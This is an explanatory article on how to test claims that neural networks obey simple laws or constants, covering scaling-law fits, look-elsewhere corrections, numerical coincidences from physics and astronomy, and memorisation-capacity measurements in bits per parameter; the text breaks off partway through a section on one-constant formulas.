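# How to test claims that neural networks obey simple laws or constants

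## What counts as a law or a constant in a trained network

Researchers who measure neural networks, which are computer programs that learn a task from examples, often report simple mathematical regularities. Some are laws, formulas that relate one measured quantity to another. For instance, a language model's error falls by about the same percentage each time its size doubles. Others are constants, single numbers such as a ratio or an exponent that recur across networks. Some of these claims have held up under testing, but others hold only under narrow conditions or result from coincidence, an overly flexible formula, or the way the researchers took their measurements.

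### Training runs and power laws

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during a training run, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. For the largest models, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns in this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

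The loss measures how bad the predictions are. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If that probability were one tenth, the loss would be 2.30.

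Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters N (the weights and other adjustable numbers), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that for each token, making a prediction takes about 2N operations and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about 4N. The whole run therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, that is about 5.9 × 10²³.

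A power law is a relation y = a·x^k, where k is the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given ample data, the loss followed L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c about 8.8 × 10¹³. Four sizes show the pattern:

| Parameters N | Loss from the formula | log₁₀ N | log₁₀ of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 6 | 0.604 |
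| 10 million | 3.37 | 7 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 8 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9 | 0.376 |

On ordinary axes, these points form a curve that flattens out. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, they form a straight line that falls 0.076 of a step for each step to the right, so its slope gives the exponent. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

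Kaplan and colleagues point out that the value of the other number in the formula, N_c, depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is tokenized, so it has no fundamental meaning. They also expected the straight line to end somewhere, since the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

### The five-constant loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that levelling-off into the formula, which has since become the standard one:

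L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because natural text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a network of limited size. A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

Their fit to more than 400 training runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, values that later reanalyses dispute. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, including a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about the same compute but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss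 is 1.94. Gopher's predicted loss is higher because it was trained on too little data for its size.

The exponent for size is 0.34 in the five-constant formula and 0.076 in the earlier law, mostly because the two laws have different functional forms, the shape of formula chosen before fitting. The 0.34 applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E. With unlimited data, the five-constant formula would give the whole loss a slope on logarithmic axes of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, on either side of 0.076. The agreement is only rough, since the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently, but it shows that an exponent has meaning only as part of its formula.

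Mistakes in such formulas cost money. The 2020 law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by about the same factor, and that the large models of the time were much too big for their compute budgets. Training costs have since risen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of training runs and found that equally good fits could differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for reaching a target loss at much larger scale.

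Safety forecasts also rely on extrapolation. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the length of tasks they could handle kept doubling every seven months. By December 2026, leading models were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, well ahead of that projection. Some abilities can also improve suddenly while overall performance improves steadily, as happened with the addition of large numbers. A law that reliably predicts the loss may therefore predict poorly when a dangerous skill will appear.

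### The case that simple laws exist

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent argument for looking for such laws. It starts from the fact that nothing in a training run is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight and loss value and knows the equation that updates the weights. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, which physics has often dealt with by describing aggregates. For example, a short equation relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without anyone having to follow each molecule.

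They offer five kinds of evidence: simplified networks with exact solutions; limits, such as infinite width, in which large networks become tractable; simple empirical laws; theories of training settings such as the learning rate, which scales each weight update; and behaviour that recurs across different systems. Their leading examples of empirical laws are scaling laws. They also cite the tendency of sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, to settle near a value fixed by the learning rate. They note that Kepler's and Boyle's laws also began as regularities in data and were explained later.

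The same paper warns that most aggregate statistics of a network do not obey a simple and general law, "or at least don't seem to until plotted against the right quantity". That qualification is reasonable, since a real law may be invisible on the wrong axes, but it also lets a researcher keep changing the axes until a straight line appears. A collection of successes cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out the quantities that people measured and then dropped. Simon and colleagues make a good case that some laws exist, but each new candidate still needs its own evidence.

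### Four strengths of claim

The weakest kind of claim is that a number recurs. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio has become a rule of thumb. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers often go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run. If many models did share the ratio, it might be because their developers had all followed the same paper.

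A stronger claim is that a formula fits, meaning that one equation with a few adjusted constants reproduces a whole set of measurements. This claim still covers only the runs that were measured.

A stronger claim is universality, which means that the same law or number holds across different architectures, data and training methods. Hoffmann and colleagues partly tested this by repeating some of their analysis on two other datasets, one of web text and one of computer code. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 and 0.53, close to their earlier result of 0.49. Other architectures are a harder test. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) surveyed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and found that several kinds of model often deviate from the usual pattern, including sparse models, which keep only part of their connections, and models that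 combine text with images.

The strongest claim is that the formula follows from a cause. Hoffmann and colleagues partially derived theirs by splitting the loss into an unavoidable part, a part due to limited size and a part due to limited training. The theory they cited suggested exponents of about one half, though for size this was shown only for simple two-layer networks. The measured exponents were 0.34 and 0.28, so the derivation supports the formula's shape but not its exponents. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

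### Rival explanations

An apparent law can be a coincidence. The standard example from physics is the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which agrees with 6π⁵ to five significant figures. *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants* (2016) examines how surprising such a match should be, given how many short expressions can be built from π and similar numbers.

The formula may also be flexible enough to fit almost anything, especially when its five constants are fitted to only a few dozen measurements. Even a straight line on logarithmic axes is weaker evidence of a power law than it seems. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* explains that any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough region, and for some curves that region covers several factors of ten. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) calls straightness necessary for a power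 law but "by no means sufficient". Both works concern how often values of different sizes occur, but the geometry is the same for a plot of loss against size.

Sometimes the way researchers measure a quantity creates the pattern they find. Developers lower the learning rate during a training run, and the loss depends on how far the rate has fallen. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the loss a shorter run with its own schedule would reach, and that this helped produce the advice to favour model size over data.

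Finally, the regularity may be real but hold only over a narrow range. Every run used to fit the five-constant formula made less than one full pass through its training text. According to Sengupta and colleagues, repeating the same text works well for up to about four passes, and further passes become worthless after about 16. Nobody has fitted the formula to runs that repeat text, as a developer who has run out of new text would have to do.

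### Four questions for any claimed law

A striking match is weaker evidence the more alternatives the researchers could have reported. If each match has a one-in-a-hundred chance of arising by accident, someone who examines a hundred independent candidates has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and it applies to choices of formula, dataset and plotting range as much as to numbers. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that such choices can change the conclusion and that papers often leave out details needed to repeat the work. In those cases, outsiders cannot count the alternatives. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the results, removes much of the problem.

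Testing a claimed regularity requires a null model, a precise statement of what one would observe if the regularity did not exist. For a number found in trained networks, an obvious null model is the same network with its random starting weights. If the number is already there, training did not produce it. A test must also account for noise, which researchers express with a confidence interval, a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated such a range by redoing their analysis on 100 random subsets of the data. For the exponent of 0.49 that links the best model size to compute, the middle 80 per cent of results ran from 0.462 to 0.534, far from the 0.73 of the earlier law. This range reflects only the chance of which runs were in the sample. A wrong formula or a bad learning-rate schedule would shift the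 whole range without widening it.

One test of a claimed law is whether it predicts held-out data, meaning measurements that played no part in choosing or fitting the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues ran such a test with Chinchilla. Their fits had put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. It scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. This is good evidence that smaller models trained on more data make better use of the same compute, but weaker evidence for any exact exponent, because it compares only two large runs, which also used different algorithms to update the weights. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the five-constant formula more strictly by fitting it to smaller runs and forecasting the loss of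 larger ones. The forecasts got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and forecast runs widened.

A scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and further fitting will not supply one. To test a supposed cause, an experimenter has to change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the result changes. Kaplan and colleagues did this with the shape of their networks. They held the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. This is good evidence that size matters far more than shape over that range. The cause of the exponent is less clear. Some of the explanations that Simon and colleagues list trace it to structure in the data, while other work suggests that the architecture and the training algorithm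 also play a part. If the data alone set the exponent, it should change with new data but not with a new architecture.

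## Matches between a measured number and a simple formula

### The proton-to-electron mass ratio

The physicist F. Lenz reported in a 1951 note that the proton-to-electron mass ratio is close to 6π⁵. The formula gives 1836.118, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed the measured value in 2015 as 1836.15267245. No accepted theory leads to 6π⁵. Whether the match means anything depends on how often a number unrelated to π would match an equally simple expression.

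Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda estimated this in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, using a deliberately naive null model. They built it in four steps:

1. They chose 14 constants: the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e, Euler's constant γ (0.577), the golden ratio (1.618) and its reciprocal (0.618).
2. They chose seven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms.
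3. They defined a simple expression as one that combines two constants with one operation and then combines the result with a third constant. The expression 6π⁵ qualifies, since it raises π to the power 5 and multiplies by 6. There are 14³ × 7² = 134,456 such expressions.
4. They generated all of them and counted what share of the numbers of a given length they hit. Each number has one digit after the decimal point, so 1836.1 is a five-digit number.

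The expressions match every one-digit and two-digit number and about 86 per cent of the three-digit numbers, but only 1.2 per cent of the five-digit numbers. The share drops because only about 2,000 of the expressions have values between 1,000 and 10,000, a range that contains 90,000 numbers with one decimal place, so the share cannot be much above 2 per cent. Amir and his colleagues conclude that Lenz's match is mildly surprising, but that a simple formula for a three-digit or four-digit constant is unremarkable.

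The 1.2 per cent figure depends heavily on the list of ingredients. Adding further constants named after mathematicians raised the share of five-digit numbers with a match to 42 per cent. The 1.2 per cent figure also applies to only a single number. If physicists had examined 20 unrelated ratios of this kind, the chance of at least one match would have been about 21 per cent.

Specifying the formula 6π⁵ also takes at least as much information as specifying the number it replaces. Picking one of 134,456 expressions takes about 17 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one of 90,000 five-digit numbers takes about 16.5 bits. The match would be impressive if a short formula reproduced many more digits than it took to specify, but 6π⁵ doesn't do this.

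Better measurements have since ruled out exact equality. The formula differs from the 2015 value by about 0.035, or about 46,000 times the measurement uncertainty. At best, 6π⁵ could approximate the result of some unknown theory that includes a small correction, but nobody has said what that correction would be.

Some matches can be dismissed without a statistical test because the number depends on a human choice of units. There are exactly 10! (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) seconds in 42 days, and a year lasts π × 10⁷ seconds to within half a per cent. Neither match would hold if the second had a different length. The constant N_c in the 2020 scaling law has the same problem because its value changes with the vocabulary. An exponent does not, because changing the units of size or loss does not change the slope on logarithmic axes.

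### A match that has a derivation

The same article describes a similar-looking match that turned out to be exact. A black body, an object that absorbs all the light that hits it, radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. For the units to balance, the constant of proportionality must be a pure number times k⁴/(h³c²), where k is Boltzmann's constant, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. That pure number is 40.8026…, and 2π⁵/15 matches the measured value to seven figures.

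Max Planck's theory of radiation explains the match. Adding up the energy radiated at all frequencies gives 2π times the integral of x³/(eˣ − 1) from zero to infinity, where x is the energy of one quantum of light divided by kT. The integral equals π⁴/15, so the pure number is 2π⁵/15. The theory therefore accounts for every part of the formula, including the 15. The other match, 6π⁵, is simpler and, unlike 2π⁵/15, fits the three-constant form of the null model, but it has no theory behind it.

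### The look-elsewhere effect

A p-value is the probability, if the null model is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Particle physicists search for new particles by looking for bumps in their data at many possible masses, so they distinguish between local and global p-values. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) explains the distinction. The local p-value applies to one mass, as if the physicists had chosen it in advance. The global p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong anywhere in the range they searched. The look-elsewhere effect is the difference between the two, and the trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

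For independent tries the correction is simple. If each of n tries has a probability p of a chance match, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

When np is much smaller than 1, this is almost equal to np, and the trial factor is about n.

Tries are often correlated, though. Two neighbouring masses share much of their data, so one fluctuation can produce a bump at both, and a hundred overlapping tries may amount to only ten separate ones. In that case the formula overcorrects. The product np is an upper limit under any kind of dependence, but it can be far too strict. Making no correction can be just as bad. In one example by the statistician R. B. Davies, scanning for the best place to apply a test raised its false alarm rate from the intended 5 per cent to 20.8 per cent.

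The most general remedy is simulation. Physicists generate artificial data that contain no new particle, run the entire search on them and record the strongest bump. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a stronger bump than the one in the real data. The same procedure works for a network constant if the researcher can write down the whole search.

In the search for the Higgs boson, the trial factor was about 100. ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the particle in 2012, found a local p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. After correction for the full range of masses searched, from 110 to 600 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), the global p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which was still strong evidence.

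Grosso and colleagues stress that "elsewhere" has no unique definition. It can mean the other masses in one plot, the other searches in the same programme, or every search at the laboratory. A fluctuation that looks remarkable to a student with one analysis may look ordinary to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds. By convention, physicists correct only for the range of their own analysis, and Grosso and colleagues ask them to state that range. A team that checks its data repeatedly as they accumulate also gets extra chances to see a fluctuation.

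The wider definitions explain why particle physics has such a strict standard. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, so chance alone would produce several that were each a 1-in-32,000 event. Luis Alvarez described a program that hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred simulated ones containing no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated plots as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, give the present threshold for a discovery as a p-value below 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and note that past claims with weaker evidence have disappeared as more data came in.

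Research on neural networks has no such threshold, and it has at least as many places to look. For a network constant, the narrowest definition of "elsewhere" covers only the expressions the researchers would have accepted for that one number. A wider definition adds the other quantities they measured, the whole formulas they tried, and the other layers of the network if they reported the layer with the best match. The widest definition includes every ratio and exponent that anyone has computed from a trained network.

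### An exponent that "equals" one third

A small calculation shows how quickly chance matches build up. Suppose a researcher measures a number between 0.1 and 10 to within ±1 per cent, and would accept a match with any of 200 expressions. Suppose also that the values of the expressions are randomly and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so that about as many fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10.

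The whole range has a width of ln 100, or 4.605, and the window of ±1 per cent has a width of 0.02. Each expression therefore has a chance of 0.02/4.605, or 0.0043, of landing in the window. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0043)^200, which is about 58 per cent. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Numbers measured | Error of each | Chance of at least one match |
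|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1% | 58% |
| 5 | ±1% | 99% |
| 1 | ±0.01% | 0.9% |

The figure of 58 per cent also depends on how the expressions are spaced. It would rise to 87 per cent if they stood at equal intervals, because no two would cover the same values. It would fall if they clustered, as 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 do.

Suppose a team fits a scaling law, measures an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.03, and claims that the true value is 1/3. Seven fractions with denominators up to 6 lie in the range from 0.1 to 0.6: 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/5. If the measured exponent were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, it would have about a 71 per cent chance of landing within 0.03 of at least one of them, so the match is almost no evidence for 1/3. An error of ±0.003 would cut the chance to about 8 per cent, but then a measured value of 0.34 would no longer agree with 1/3.

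If a theory had predicted 1/3 in advance, only that fraction would count as a success, but a measurement with an error of ±0.03 would still agree with it by accident 12 per cent of the time. The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues also gave 0.34 for the size exponent, but the theory they cited had suggested about 1/2. Anyone who now proposed 1/3 for that exponent would be using the same data to choose the value and to test it. A fair test would need new training runs with a smaller error, and preferably a theory that also predicted when the exponent should differ from 1/3.

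### Planetary distances and the hydrogen spectrum

The hardest coincidences to judge are those that have made correct predictions. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. Taking the Earth's distance as 1, the rule gives 0.4 for Mercury and 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^m for the others, with m = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Astronomers knew of six planets, and none of them matched m = 3, which falls between Mars and Jupiter.

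| Body | Distance from the rule | Actual distance | Error of the rule | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% | Antiquity |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% | Antiquity |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% | Antiquity |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% | Antiquity |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% | Antiquity |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% | 1781 |
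| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% | 1846 |

Uranus was close to the next distance in the series, and Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, filled the gap. Both distances were held-out predictions, but the rule then failed for Neptune. Astronomers found Neptune after Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where an unseen body must be to disturb the motion of Uranus.

The rule's success with Uranus is more impressive than its success with Ceres. The midpoint between Mars and Jupiter on a logarithmic scale is 2.81, so anyone who expected roughly even spacing on that scale would have placed a missing planet where Ceres is. For Uranus, multiplying Saturn's distance by the ratio of Saturn's distance to Jupiter's gives 17.6, which is 8 per cent too small, while the rule was only 2 per cent off.

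Statisticians have disagreed about which null model to test the Titius-Bode rule against, as Hayes and Tremaine (1998) recount in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*. In 1969 I. J. Good compared the rule with the hypothesis that the planets lie at random distances, spread evenly in logarithm. Bradley Efron objected in 1971 that this was the wrong comparison and used a null model in which the gaps between neighbouring planets grow with distance from the Sun, a much weaker regularity than the rule. The observed distances were then only 8/5 times as probable under the rule as under the null, and Efron saw no compelling evidence that the rule was more than an artefact. Conway and Zelenka repeated the analysis in 1988, leaving out only Pluto and applying a more realistic penalty to the rule for the omission. They found a ratio of about 1, so the data favoured neither model.

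Efron's choice makes physical sense, because planets on close orbits disturb one another and a crowded system does not last. Hayes and Tremaine fitted rules of this type to random systems that met a condition for stability. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) reports that such systems generally fit better than purely random ones and about as well as our own. The paper also examines 32 planetary systems with a single star, including ours. In at least six, a straight line accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of distance, but the paper reports that randomly generated systems can easily fit as well. Distances sorted from smallest to largest always rise, so a plot of them against their rank tends to look fairly straight.

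For two centuries, astronomers could test the rule only on the planetary system it was derived from. Researchers who find a regularity in neural networks are in a much better position, because they can train new networks to test it on.

Johann Balmer's formula for hydrogen also began as arithmetic without a theory. Hot hydrogen gives off visible light at four main wavelengths. In 1885 Balmer found that they equal 364.56 nanometres multiplied by n²/(n² − 4), with n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. For n = 3, the formula gives 656.2 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. With one adjustable constant, it matched all four measurements to within about 3 parts in 100,000, whereas the Titius–Bode rule uses two constants and a special case for Mercury and still misses by several per cent. Balmer's formula also worked for ultraviolet hydrogen lines that he had not used to find it.

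In 1913 Niels Bohr derived Balmer's formula from a model of the atom in which the electron can have only certain energies. He could calculate the formula's constant from the electron's mass and charge, Planck's constant and the speed of light. The derivation came 28 years after the formula, so the lack of a theory had not been a good reason to dismiss it. Its precision and its success with new lines had already distinguished it from the planetary rule.

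### Storage capacity in bits per parameter

Several teams have measured how many bits of information a language model can store per parameter. The number is a useful test case because teams using different data have obtained different values, even though some of the results are stable enough across a wide range of models to look like a constant of nature.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information neural networks store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a pronoun and a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. These details amount to about 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. They turned the facts into English sentences and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the text. From the loss on the names and facts alone, they calculated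 the minimum number of bits a network must store to predict them that well. Dividing this minimum by the network's number of parameters gives the capacity ratio.

With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best ratio was consistently about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models with the GPT-2 design and 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. It also held for other designs, even after Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the MLP layers, which process each position of the text separately. They called it a "universal rule" for that amount of training. With only 100 exposures, the ratio fell to about 1, and differences between designs appeared. Storing each trained parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference, but storing it in 4 bits reduced the ratio to 0.7.

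Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a compression program using a trained model's probabilities could encode a sequence in 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604. The team added up the memorised bits over all sequences, repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

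Morris and colleagues' main estimate of capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter. The average over their models was 3.51 when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23. Doubling the precision of every parameter added only 9 per cent to the capacity. They describe their measurements as a lower limit, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

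The figures of 2 and 3.6 do not contradict each other, because the experiments measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also use capacity to learn English sentences, while Morris and colleagues count every token of their random data. The models were also trained for different lengths of time. For the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table, a dataset just big enough to fill the model would have appeared more than 50,000 times during training, compared with 1,000 times for each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented facts. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time to measure how much each contributes.

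*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token measurement on an existing model with 2.2 million parameters and obtained 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier 3.83. It also showed that the result depends on how long the model is trained. The figure was 3.04 after 16,000 steps and was still rising slowly at 256,000.

Tan and colleagues then froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. At nearly equal size, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 and one on the attention layers, which pass information between positions, stored 2.03. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights seemed to store only 0.71, because the network's output was too small in scale to give any token a probability above about 2 per cent. Adding a single trainable number to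 rescale the output raised the figure to 3.23, so most of the apparent difference in memory had come from this limit on the output.

Two other teams found much lower values for complete networks. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the same framework to small transformers that had to memorise one random label per example, and obtained 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks on random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, showing some sequences far more often than others. They counted all 100 bits of a sequence as memorised once the network predicted 90 per cent of them correctly. Their estimate was between 0.5 and 1 bits per parameter.

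| Measurement | Material stored | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Facts about invented people | Bits needed for the names and facts | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Same | Same | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Reduction in compressed length | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | Same | 3.95 |
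| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | Same | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Improvement over uniform guessing | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | Sequences at 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

Some values in the table also match simple formulas or earlier results. The value 0.785 agrees with π/4 to all three digits. Song and Ye rightly draw no conclusion from this, because a three-digit match with some simple expression is close to what the null model for 6π⁵ predicts. The value 2 matches an older theoretical result, cited by Morris and colleagues, that a single-layer perceptron (the simplest kind of neural network) can store up to 2 bits per parameter. There is more reason to take this match seriously, because both numbers concern storage. But the measured values run from 0.5 to about 4, so one of them was likely to fall near 2, and the figure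 for facts reaches 2 only after enough training. No derivation connects the perceptron result to transformers that store biographies.

A measured number can be useful even if it isn't universal. Morris and colleagues used capacity to predict how well an outsider could tell whether a text had been in a model's training data. They fitted a formula based on the ratio of capacity to dataset size, then tested it on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three dataset sizes. Five of the six results came within 0.04 of the prediction, and the other missed by 0.09. This held-out test supports the claim that capacity is proportional to model size more than it supports the value of 3.6 bits per parameter, because the formula's fitted constants would have compensated for any other value.

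*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of models whose developers keep it secret. It argues from a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter that a model that knows more obscure facts must be larger. Its estimates also do not depend on the exact capacity, because they come from a line fitted to the scores of 93 models of known size on a test of such facts. They are rough, with a 90 per cent range that extends about threefold in either direction.

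Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the proportionality itself. They argue that earlier teams trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. For each of 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact perfectly within 40,000 exposures. The necessary width grew as the logarithm of the number of facts. They rejected a power law and every other alternative they tried, using a statistical test that compares a curve's misfit with the scatter between repeated measurements. If they are right, the number of facts grows exponentially with width, and the parameters inside the transformer layer grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts.

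Those parameters cannot be storing all the information. Each independent random fact needs some minimum number of bits, and a parameter of fixed precision can store only so many, so a large enough set of facts will exceed their capacity. The rest has to be in the embedding table, which holds a list of trainable numbers for each vocabulary item. Basareh and colleagues leave this table out of their main parameter count, although it grows with the number of facts in their experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li count all the trainable parameters. The new result is good evidence about how wide a small transformer has to be, but whether it contradicts a constant number of bits per parameter depends on which parameters one counts.

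## Curves fitted to a single series of training runs

When training runs differ only in scale, the loss usually falls smoothly and slowly, so many formulas can follow it closely. A formula can therefore fit the whole series by accident, even though this seems less likely than matching one number by accident. The formulas disagree mainly outside the measured range, where developers want to use them.

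### Formulas that agree on the data

Suppose a measured quantity falls from 1 to 0.794 as the scale of training rises from 1 to 10. A power law, a logarithm, and a power law with a floor of 0.5 all fit this fall about equally well.

| x | x^(−0.1) | 1 − 0.0893·ln x | 0.5 + 0.5·x^(−0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.383 | 0.602 |
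| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | −0.234 | 0.521 |

Between x = 1 and x = 10, the logarithm stays within 0.7 per cent of the power law, and the version with a floor within 0.9 per cent. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a formula accounts for. If the power law were exactly true, the logarithm would still have an R² of about 0.995 over this range. At x = 1,000,000, however, the power law gives 0.25, the version with a floor gives 0.52, and the logarithm gives a negative number.

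The logarithm reaches zero at x = 73,000, and a loss cannot be negative, so the logarithm must fail somewhere before that point. Ruling it out does not establish the power law, because a power law with a floor also stays positive, and it predicts twice as high a loss at x = 1,000,000 as the power law without one. Over a short range, a high floor with a steep exponent gives almost the same curve as no floor with a shallow exponent.

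Widening the range of measurements helps more than adding runs within it. If the measurements covered x = 1 to x = 1,000, a logarithm that matched the power law at both ends would differ from it by up to 6 per cent in between.

### A single constant that can fit any data

Researchers often judge how flexible a formula is by counting its adjustable constants. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi proved that a formula with one constant can fit any scatter plot as closely as desired, so this method can fail completely. According to Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018), the constants in his examples have hundreds or thousands of digits, and one wrong digit soon produces a very different picture.

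Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, proved a similar result for the formula

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

where x = 0, 1, 2 and so on numbers the data points, τ is the number of binary digits kept for each point, and α is the adjustable constant.

The constant's digits store the data. For example, the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10 in binary. Joining their digits gives 0.110110, or 0.84375 in decimal. The first two binary digits give back 0.75. Multiplying the number by 4 and dropping the whole-number part moves the next two digits to the front, which gives 0.25, and repeating the step gives 0.5. The sine function can also recover stored values, but with a smooth curve.

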